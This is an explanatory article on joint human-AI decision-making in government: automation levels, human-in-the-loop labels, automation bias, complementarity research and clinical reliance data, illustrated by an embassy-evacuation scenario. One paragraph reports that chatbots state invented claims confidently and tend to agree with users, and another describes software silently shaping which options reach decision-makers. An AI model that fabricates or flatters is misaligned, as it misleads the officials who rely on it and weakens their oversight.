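# Who decides when people rely on AI: joint human-AI decision-making, automation bias and the oversight of foreign policy

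## What does it mean for a person and an AI system to decide together?

In human-AI decision-making, a person takes advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system and then makes the decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious patch, or a driver picks one of three routes on a navigation app. In both cases the software is a decision-support system, which supplies information, predictions or recommendations while a person makes the final choice. Such systems are older than the current wave of AI. Early ones applied rules that programmers had written by hand, while many newer ones find statistical patterns in large amounts of data.

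Researchers now often study the person and the AI as one unit, a joint human-AI system, whose output is the final decision. One hope behind this work is complementarity, in which the pair is more accurate than either alone. Governments have a further reason to care, since a minister, unlike software, answers to a parliament for a decision. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect existing AI systems to inform states' decisions on whether and when to go to war, and they call this "imminent and inevitable". Their evidence of present use is more modest, consisting mainly of reported trials of programs that predict an adversary's attacks and of AI's existing indirect influence through intelligence analysis.

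### The stages of a decision

A decision involves several stages, which people and machines can divide between them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) still uses this scheme, applying it to present-day AI agents to determine where a human must stay. In one of its examples, the AI does the analysis and the person in charge decides. In government, one person may draw up the options, another recommend one and a third choose, so it helps to split the third stage into three, for a total of six stages.

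Suppose a foreign ministry has forty people in an embassy, and part of the host country's army has mutinied. The minister must decide tonight whether to evacuate them.

- **Gathering information.** Software collects local radio, social media posts, flight data and diplomatic cables, translates them, and puts thirty items out of four thousand in front of the crisis desk.
- **Analysing it.** A second program puts the probability that the airport will close within three days at 15 per cent.
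- **Drawing up options.** A chatbot drafts three: keep everyone in place, send home families and non-essential staff, or close the embassy and fly everyone out.
- **Recommending one.** The chatbot ranks the partial withdrawal first and adds a paragraph of reasons.
- **Choosing.** The minister reads a two-page note and signs the partial withdrawal.
- **Carrying out.** Software allocates seats, messages the staff and books hotel rooms in a neighbouring capital.

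The minister chose, and nobody overrode the choice. But the note never included a fourth option, driving the staff south to a consulate in a calm province, because the chatbot did not generate it. A radio report that the airport was short of fuel ranked thirty-first and stayed in the database. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) call this "AI agenda control", meaning that AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. They list it beside two more visible ways people lose influence: fewer humans in decision-making roles, and AI systems that hold decision-making power of their own.

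Ministers have always depended on other people to choose what goes into their briefings, but they can ask a desk officer what was left out and why. When software makes the selection, the ministry can answer that question only if it kept a record of what the program discarded and somebody thinks to check it.

The central question about such arrangements is therefore whether the person who signs can remain the person who decides. When the minister signs, they exercise formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision. Whether they also have real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, depends on what happened in the four stages before the signature.

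### Levels of automation, and the loop

At any one stage, a system can do a little or a lot. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has a ten-level scale, from a system that "offers no assistance" to one that acts with no human intervention. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, uses five levels, which are easier to remember. For the embassy's flights, software at the first level lists flights and an officer picks one. At the second, it selects a flight and books it once the officer approves. At the third, it books the flight after thirty minutes unless the officer cancels. At the fourth, it books the flight and then informs the officer, and at the fifth, it books without informing anyone. A program that only sorts incoming reports falls below all five levels, and the FAA chapter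 treats such software separately, as "information automation".

At the third level, unlike the second, the system acts even if the officer does nothing, so forty people could be flown out while the officer is asleep. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers to go no further than a system that suggests a preferred alternative. A ministry that followed this rule could let software book the hotel rooms but not order the evacuation. The rule is less useful for the filter that cut four thousand items to thirty, because the filter orders nothing but may still determine the decision.

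Soldiers and politicians usually reduce these scales to three phrases. With a human in the loop, a system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without further human involvement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to three categories in US weapons policy: weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, weapons whose operator can monitor and halt an engagement, and weapons that select and engage targets on their own once someone has activated them.

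DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the US Department of Defense should stop evaluating AI in these terms. One complaint is that the label depends on how the process is defined. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. A driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if it is managing speed and distance. A second complaint is that the phrases set no standard for the quality of the human's part, so a glance counts as much as an hour's study. Both complaints apply to the embassy. The minister is in the loop for the evacuation decision but out of the loop for the filter that fed it, and a spokesman could truthfully report either. The phrases are still useful for showing whether anything happens when no person acts. They also matter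 in practice. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

An autonomous system acts on its own output. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares how autonomous weapons and decision-support systems lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The safety of a decision-support system therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

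The same machine can support a human decision or make the decision itself, depending on how it is configured. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Erskine and Miller apply this distinction to the start of wars. An automated response to a cyber attack could amount to a resort to force that no person ordered. With decision support, people remain the "final arbiters", even if the software has displaced some of their former advisers.

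The form of the advice also affects how well anyone can check it. A statistical predictor answers one fixed question with a number or a category, like the 15 per cent for the airport. The ministry can test such a program against its record by checking whether the airport closed on about 15 per cent of the occasions when the program gave that figure. A chatbot takes almost any question and replies in prose. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage.

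Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why this makes reliance harder to study and manage. A reply can be partly right. The model may state an invented claim as confidently as a fact, and it tends to agree with the user. Because it can respond on any subject, people may assume it is competent in all of them. In the embassy case, the chatbot's memo might give the correct road distances but mention a ceasefire that nobody has signed. Erskine and Miller go further, arguing that such models "always make things up", with results that sometimes match reality. Their claim is about how the models produce text. It gives no error rate, and a ministry would need to know the rate for the relevant kind of question before relying on the memo.

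### Reliance and its failures

Reliance means letting an AI system's output shape or settle one's decision, as when the crisis desk reads only the thirty items that the software picked. Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. For example, a desk officer who cannot read the local language relies on the machine translation even if they distrust it.

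The main terms for reliance that goes wrong are these:

| Term | Meaning | Example from the embassy |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Following AI advice that is wrong, or following it more than its accuracy warrants | The minister keeps everyone in place on a "low risk" rating from a program that nobody has tested on mutinies |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting AI advice that is right, or using it less than its accuracy warrants | The ambassador dismisses a correct warning that the airport will close |
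| Automation bias | The tendency to over-rely on automated output, even against contrary evidence | A desk officer forwards the rating "calm" after hearing gunfire down the telephone |
| Algorithm aversion | The tendency to reject algorithmic advice in favour of human judgement, even when the algorithm is known to be better | After one false alarm the ministry goes back to its own hunches, though the program has the better record |
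| Error of commission | Acting on wrong automated advice | Staff drive to an airport that the software wrongly lists as open |
| Error of omission | Failing to act because the automated system raised no alert | Nobody checks on the embassy's school, because no warning about it appeared |

Experimenters commonly measure reliance by asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterward. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four cases, according to whether people keep or change their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong, or when it was wrong and the advice is right. Changing a right answer to follow wrong advice is over-reliance, while keeping a wrong answer despite right advice is the opposite failure. When the first answer and the advice agree, the method cannot detect reliance. Reliance is even harder to detect outside the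 laboratory, because few ministers write down an opinion before reading a briefing.

None of this makes reliance a fault in itself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had eighty students perform simulated flight tasks, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told the aided students that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. It gave wrong instructions on six others, and the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Yet over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 and the unaided students to about 84. Compared with the unaided students, they got about eleven more events right where the aid was correct and about six fewer where it was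 wrong or silent. If mistakes on the twelve events where the aid failed had been twice as serious as mistakes elsewhere, the aided group would have done worse overall.

The same calculation applies to the embassy. Suppose the only choice is to leave or to stay, and the ministry judges that being trapped by a closed airport is twenty times as bad as leaving unnecessarily. Leaving is then the better choice whenever the chance of closure is above one in twenty-one, or about 5 per cent. A sound forecast of 15 per cent therefore justifies evacuation, even though 85 of every 100 such evacuations will prove unnecessary. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would wrongly count those 85 as over-reliance. But if the program overstates the danger fourfold, the true chance is below 4 per cent and staying is the better choice.

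Relying on a system the right amount is also different from relying on it in the right cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separately measures the loss from relying too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell when the AI is the better guide. Suppose an official and a program disagree in 100 cases, and the program is right in 60 of them and the official in the other 40. An official who could always tell which of them was right would decide all 100 cases correctly. One who always followed the program would decide 60 correctly, and the shortfall would come entirely from relying on it too much. One who followed it in 60 cases picked at random would rely on it the ideal amount but would decide, on average, 52 correctly.

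## Why did research move from contests between people and machines to joint decisions?

Suppose again that an official and a program disagree in 100 cases and that the program is right in 60 of them. In a contest, the program would win 60 to 40, which suggests letting it decide. Much early research on people and machines aimed to produce scores of this kind. But a ministry that uses decision-support software needs to know how many of the 100 cases the official would get right after seeing the program's answers, and the score doesn't show that.

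### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of forecasting how a person will fare. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the evidence about someone, such as a prisoner who has applied for parole, perhaps talks to colleagues, and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation or a table turns the evidence into a forecast, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Both methods can use the same evidence, and an equation can even include a nurse's note that a patient is withdrawn.

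In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe early comparisons between experts and formulas, in which the experts did poorly. The first they know of is a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois by the sociologist Burgess. He counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and previous offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors forecast new students' grades after reading test results and questionnaires and interviewing each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did,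 and men's grades better.

Meehl found about twenty such studies in 1954, and after a later correction to one, the experts did not do better than the formula in any of them. The 1996 review covered 136 studies. Grove and Meehl counted a difference as decisive if it was roughly as large as the gap between 60 and 50 per cent correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula, and more. The eight studies that favoured the experts had no subject or type of expert in common, so Grove and Meehl could not identify a field in which to prefer the expert.

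Grove and Meehl conclude that where a tested formula exists, it should be used to make the prediction. Some professionals reply that they use both a formula and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of an applicant to dental school. If the equation predicts success and the admissions committee predicts failure, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant, so it has to know which is right more often.

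That argument holds if the school must always follow the same source. But comparing the experts' own forecasts with the formula's cannot show whether a committee could tell when the formula was wrong in cases where the two disagreed.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends to foreign policy. The studies dealt with health and human behaviour, where similar cases come up often. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic can check a borrowed formula by counting its hits and misses over a few hundred patients. A foreign ministry could do that for visa applications, but not for mutinies near its embassies or decisions to go to war, because it will never have a few hundred of either. This does not favour the minister over a formula, because the minister's judgement also lacks a track record in such cases.

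### Lists of strengths, and a chess match

The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors had attempted something more general in a 1951 report on air traffic control. They listed what people did better than the machines of the day and what machines did better than people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the list, which in shortened form runs as follows:

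| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deduction and calculation |
| Reasoning from examples to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
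| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers who take the list literally give each function to whichever party performs it better. The minister would then keep the embassy decision because machines in 1951 could not exercise judgement. The report warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. De Winter and Dodou point out that machine learning is a form of reasoning from examples, which the list assigned to people. Fitts later called the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading". Engineers kept using the list, and Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) returned to it in *Fitts' List Revisited* for a physical task that a person and a robot share.

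The most famous contests between people and machines were chess matches. In 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue with three wins, one loss and two draws. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch with two wins, one loss and three draws, according to AJK Projects' *bet on centaurs*. Its margin was only one game, but The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), a chess column, calls modern chess computers "qualitatively stronger than the human world champion". If the only aim is to find the best move, the machine should therefore choose it.

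### The idea of a partnership

In the spring and summer of 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his own working hours. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, which meant looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. Once, he needed to compare six experiments that each used a different definition of the same measure. He spent hours putting the figures into a common form, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds.

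In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) admits that the diary he kept of his own work is a poor sample because it covers only one person. Still, it showed a use for computers that a contest would miss, because the clerical work and the insight were steps in the same thinking. He proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, put forward hypotheses, judge results and handle very unlikely situations. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and do the routine work between decisions.

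This division of labour looks much like Fitts's. Licklider added a rapid exchange between person and computer, beginning while the person was still working out what the problem was. He imagined a commander directing a battle with the computers of his day. The commander would formulate a problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and receive twenty feet of paper covered in numbers the following week, after the battle was over.

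Licklider distinguished his partnership from systems that designers had tried and failed to make fully automatic, which left human operators to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He also expected the partnership to end, because machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually. He thought the period of working together might last "10 or 500" years.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods later studied the person and the machine together as one unit. In *Cognitive systems engineering*, first published in 1983, they observe that an operator works from a mental model of the machine, and that the designer builds an image of the operator into the machine. The designer's job is to make that image fit the people who will use it.

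Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, applied this approach to AI advice. He described an imaginary but typical expert program of the time, which asks the user for data, works out a solution and offers it for acceptance or rejection. This leaves the user to fetch data for the machine and catch its mistakes. Woods gave several reasons why even an accurate program could work poorly with its user. Users who carry the responsibility but can only say yes or no may accept everything or reject everything. Researchers knew very little about how well people recognise another party's wrong answers. Users who stop solving problems themselves may also lose the skill to check the program's solutions. Woods concluded that the user and machine together might do no better than the machine alone, and perhaps worse.

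He had a different kind of adviser in mind, partly because of research on staff who helped people use a university computer. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for some facts and then announced a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the user's. In the better sessions, the two worked out together what the problem was. Software modelled on the better sessions would comment on the user's own plan. For the embassy, it might warn that nobody has requested the landing permits that the evacuation flights need, and let embassy staff rank the options.

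### The quarrel over the list

Woods also quotes a description of a program that lays out nearly all of an integrated circuit but stops with five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to connect them does not know why the program put everything else where it did, and so must rethink the layout from the beginning. The work left to the engineer looks small, but it is harder than it was before the program took over the rest.

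In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) make this a general objection to dividing tasks by listing what people and machines each do better. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) People who divide tasks this way assume that a machine can take over its share and leave the person's share unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the person's work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

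De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts by arguing that the 1951 report had already raised most of these concerns. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they fail, and it noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at manual flying. They also argue that theories of partnership do not help a designer decide whether to automate a particular function. This second point has some force. A ministry deciding whether to buy a forecasting program gets little help from the advice that its staff and the program should work well together. The list does provide an answer, but one based on the assumption that the staff will work as they did before the program arrived.

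### Why two separate scores do not give the joint score

Studying people and AI together makes practical sense because most systems used in consequential work advise people rather than replace them. The result depends partly on which advice the person accepts, so testing the software alone does not measure how well decisions turn out in use.

Separate accuracy scores for people and AI do not show how well the two could decide together. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from people and an AI model to 3,957 questions about the work of AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and the model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. Both were right on about 50 per cent of the questions, only the people on 12.7 per cent, and only the model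 on 15.5 per cent. Someone who accepted every answer the two shared, and chose one whenever they differed, could therefore be right on anywhere from 50 to 78 per cent of the questions.

Shi and colleagues also looked at people who saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, before choosing. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent. But on the questions that the model got wrong when working alone, people with this help were right 20.6 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for people without it. On the questions the model got right, people with help did 7.3 points better. These comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the difference, but they show that a nearly unchanged average can hide a large loss in the cases where an independent check is most useful. Formulas for choosing automatically between the human and AI answers did not solve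 the problem either. Across 260 set-ups, the best formula in each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi judge in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) that theory is now fairly strong on how people compare with algorithms but still limited on when combining the two improves accuracy. Meehl had left the second question open by allowing for rare "broken leg" cases, in which a person correctly sees that the formula is wrong.

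### The argument in national security writing

The same argument now appears in writing for soldiers and defence officials. In Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (2026), the human factors researcher Myke Cohen traces it to Fitts and Licklider. Cohen treats trustworthiness as a property of the person and the AI together, and wants developers to design and test the interaction between them. His example is a program that gives an answer marked "90% confident". An airport security officer might search the bag anyway, because a missed bomb would be catastrophic, while a clinician might find the same figure implausibly high for a diagnosis. Testing the program alone would not reveal this difference. Cohen accepts that experiments with people are expensive and often lag behind new models, and proposes reserving them for advances likely to change how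 people decide.

His case rests on the premise that law and ethics rule out fully automating consequential national security decisions. That premise concerns what states may do and is not evidence that a person makes the decisions more accurate. States do not always honour it, as the Patriot missile system's auto-fire mode shows.

Peter Layton makes a similar argument in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He suggests that the interaction between human and machine may matter more than which is in charge, and that designers can and must choose how much weight each receives. He worries that software favours what can be counted, so a joint team might come to focus more on wearing down an enemy's troops and equipment and less on breaking the enemy's will, which cannot be counted.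 He wonders whether this contributed to the static fighting in Ukraine in 2023, and concedes that the idea is "conceivable, but unprovable".

His advice about weighting still raises the question of who is in charge. If a designer gives the program's forecast more weight than the desk officer's report, the designer has settled part of the decision before the minister sees it.

### Does a human partner still help in chess?

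Chess is a rare long-running test of joint decisions. After his defeat in 1997, Kasparov helped to popularise Advanced Chess, in which people play with a computer's help. Eight large "freestyle" tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, and the mixed teams became known as centaurs. *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) explains that the human usually contributed most by deciding which program to follow when several disagreed. *The Rise and Fall* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a powerful machine alone, and even a strong player with a machine but a worse process.

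The evidence from those years mostly suggests that teams of people and computers played better than computers alone, though less clearly than Kasparov's remark implies. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle entrants with about as many by unaided computers from the same period, using a later and stronger program to judge the moves. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when players were ranked by how often they chose that program's preferred move, but did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors. Some of the teams' advantage may have come from running several programs at once, as many did.

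Correspondence chess shows what happened next. Players have days or weeks for each move and may use any software. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a 2017 game that he won with a new twelfth move, which seemed to lose a piece at first glance and in a shallow computer search. He came up with the idea himself and confirmed it with the computer. He later won the world championship that began in 2020, but with only two wins and fourteen draws. According to The Spectator, one win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding such cases, the other 120 games in the event produced one win.

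The human contribution had clearly become too small to win many games, but so many draws do not prove that it was zero. Every entrant could combine a person with powerful software, and two nearly faultless sides will draw whatever they consist of. A match between such a team and the same software running alone would be a better test. After the programs' latest improvements, Edwards saw slow manoeuvring in blocked positions as the main remaining hope, and one long attempt at this in the final ended in a draw. The centaurs' old job of choosing between programs has returned because strong engines now work on different principles, but Marginal Revolution reports that a program does the choosing.

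Foreign policy lacks the fixed rules and clear results of chess, so the time it took for people to stop improving on chess software is a poor guide to when officials will stop adding anything. The history is more troubling for officials who only pick among options that software has produced, because the human players in centaur (human-computer) teams did the same job and eventually stopped adding anything.

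### What the contest is still needed for

Suppose that a visa officer makes the right decision in 70 per cent of cases when working alone and 77 per cent when using a program, while the program alone is right in 80 per cent. A ministry that compared its staff's decisions before and after buying the program would correctly report a gain of seven percentage points. But on accuracy alone, the ministry would do better to let the program decide. It would find this out only by testing the program alone, as contests between people and machines do, so any case for the joint system has to begin with that comparison.

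The ministry may still have good reasons to keep the officer. For example, an applicant may be entitled to an explanation from a person, or the minister may have to answer for refusals in parliament. But in this case keeping the officer leads to three more wrong decisions in every hundred, and the ministry should be able to explain why its reasons justify the extra errors.

If the argument for keeping the officer involved is accuracy, it has to be tested again whenever the program improves. A list from 1951 or a trial of last year's version is not enough evidence. A better program may also change how the officer behaves. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which people become less willing to correct an algorithm that performs much better than they do. The ministry therefore has to retest the officer, the program and the two together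 on the same cases.

It can do that every year for visas, but for an embassy evacuation it would have to rely on past crises, whose outcomes may already be in a chatbot's training data.

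## When does a person with an AI decide better than either alone?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity in terms of loss, a number that measures how far a set of answers falls short of the truth. A person and an AI achieve complementarity on a set of cases with known answers when the loss of their joint decisions, L(HAI), is smaller than both the person's loss alone, L(H), and the AI's loss alone, L(AI).

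The visa officer who improved from 70 to 77 per cent with a program's help fails this test, because the program scored 80 alone. Researchers call this kind of improvement over the person alone human augmentation. Whether a pair passes also depends on how much each kind of error counts. If a ministry treats trapped staff as twenty times as bad as a needless evacuation, a pair that passes on plain accuracy may fail once errors are weighted that way.

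### The average record

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. To compare results as different as diagnoses and essay scores, it uses Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual results. People with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these figures mostly describe decision support.

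Results differed by type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19. That gain comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer. Under this classification, drafting options for an embassy evacuation is a creation task and choosing one is a decision task.

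Results differed by a larger margin depending on who was better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both parties by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design on two tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. One possible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer.

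These experiments mostly predate chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with an AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The agents may have misread some papers, since the human checks covered only 30 at each stage, but the pattern matches the earlier results.

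Only 171 of those 1,955 comparisons also measured how accurate the AI was alone. For the other nine-tenths, nobody can tell from the experiment whether keeping the person involved made the decisions more accurate.

In the newer analysis, the AI outperformed people by a wider margin on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creative ones. Part of the 2024 contrast between deciding and creating may therefore reflect whether the person or the AI was stronger. Complementarity was greater in experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task, of which there had been only three in 2024. Dividing the work may not be the cause, because these experiments may have differed in other ways too.

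### Eight paths to a decision

Researchers have to follow individual cases from the first judgement to the final decision to see where a joint decision gains or loses accuracy. Campagner and colleagues give each case a three-digit code, which shows whether the person's initial judgement, the AI's output and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, the code is 101 if an ambassador correctly expects an airport to close and keeps that view after a program predicts that it will stay open.

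This gives eight possible reliance patterns. The table shows how often each occurred in two of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

| Code | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person wrong, AI right; person keeps the wrong answer | 238 | 251 |
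| 011 | Person wrong, AI right; person switches to the right answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person right, AI wrong; person switches to the wrong answer | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person right, AI wrong; person keeps the right answer | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |
| | Total | 1,548 | 10,580 |

Meehl's "broken leg" cases are those coded 100 or 101, in which the person is right at first and the AI is wrong. The name comes from his example in which a formula is used to predict that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. In the formal version, such cases must have a probability above zero in both directions, meaning that a doctor sometimes finds a disease the AI missed and sometimes clears a patient the AI flagged. These cases do not guarantee complementarity, because the person may drop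 the right answer (100) or, in other cases, overrule the AI when it is right (010).

### The two conditions

Campagner and colleagues state two conditions, writing Pr for the probability of a pattern.

- **Human Correction:** Pr(101) > Pr(010). When people hold to their own answer against the AI's, they are right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** Pr(011) > Pr(100). When people give up their own answer for the AI's, the change is right more often than wrong.

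Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the person always keeps their answer when the AI agrees with it. Then complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. The proof only requires comparing columns of right and wrong answers.

1. Compare the final decisions with the AI's answers. They score the same wherever both are right or both are wrong. The final decisions gain on the AI in patterns 001 and 101 and lose to it in 010 and 110. Their lead over the AI is therefore Pr(001) + Pr(101) − Pr(010) − Pr(110).
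2. Compare the final decisions with the person's first judgements in the same way. They gain in 001 and 011 and lose in 100 and 110, so their lead is Pr(001) + Pr(011) − Pr(100) − Pr(110).
3. In patterns 001 and 110, the person and the AI gave the same answer and the final decision was different. The assumption rules this out, so both probabilities are zero.
4. The lead over the AI is now Pr(101) − Pr(010), and the lead over the person is Pr(011) − Pr(100). Complementarity means that both leads are positive, which is what the two conditions require.

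If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough by itself, because decisions that beat the AI must also beat the person. If people sometimes depart from answers they share with the AI, the full sums in the first two steps still give the exact result.

Many foreign policy choices have more than two options, so a person and an AI may settle on an answer that neither first proposed, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. For instance, a desk officer might want to keep the embassy staff in place, a chatbot might recommend flying them out, and the two might agree, after discussing both plans, to drive them south. If driving was right, the code is 001, although nobody abandoned a shared answer. The two conditions would still guarantee complementarity as long as nobody abandoned a shared answer, but a pair could also achieve it without meeting them.

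### Two clinical cases

In the knee study, radiologists at Italian hospitals classified MRI scans, saw the output of a simulated AI system and then made a final decision. Their first judgements were right 76 per cent of the time, the AI's output 80 per cent and their final decisions 77 per cent.

Algorithmic Correction held because, when the radiologists switched to the AI's answer, they were right 46 times and wrong 21 times. Human Correction failed because, when they kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. They abandoned an answer they shared with the AI only 12 times, so the simple conditions come close to the exact result. Counting those 12 cases, the radiologists' final decisions contained 15 more right answers than their first judgements and 46 fewer than the AI's.

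In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with a real AI tool. Their first judgements were right 77 per cent of the time, the AI's answers 73 per cent and the final decisions 80 per cent. Both conditions held, with 954 cases against 251 for Human Correction and 827 against 540 for Algorithmic Correction. The final decisions included 775 more right answers than the AI's and 359 more than the doctors' first judgements.

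A fifth of that improvement came from cases where the AI had agreed with the endoscopists' first answer. They changed their answer in 418 of these cases, for a net gain of 72 right answers. Looking at the clip again may have helped, and a comparison group that looked twice without an AI would show how much.

The knee study had more room for complementarity than the colorectal study. The radiologist, the AI or both were initially right in 95 per cent of cases, 14 percentage points above the AI's score. In the colorectal study, the endoscopist, the AI or both were right in 87 per cent, 10 points above the endoscopists' score. The endoscopists did better because of how they settled disagreements with the AI.

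### Was it a dominance trap?

Complementarity appeared in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues interpret these failures as signs of the dominance trap, in which people become less willing to correct a strong AI.

The knee counts do not fit that reading, because the radiologists erred far more often by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. When they began with a right answer and the AI gave wrong advice, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases (91 per cent), so they were still willing to overrule the AI. When they began with a wrong answer and the AI gave right advice, they accepted it in only 46 of 284 cases (16 per cent).

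If the radiologists had never dropped a right answer to follow wrong advice, they would have got 21 more cases right and still finished 25 behind the AI. If they had instead accepted right advice in 47 of the 238 cases where they rejected it, they would have beaten the AI by one case.

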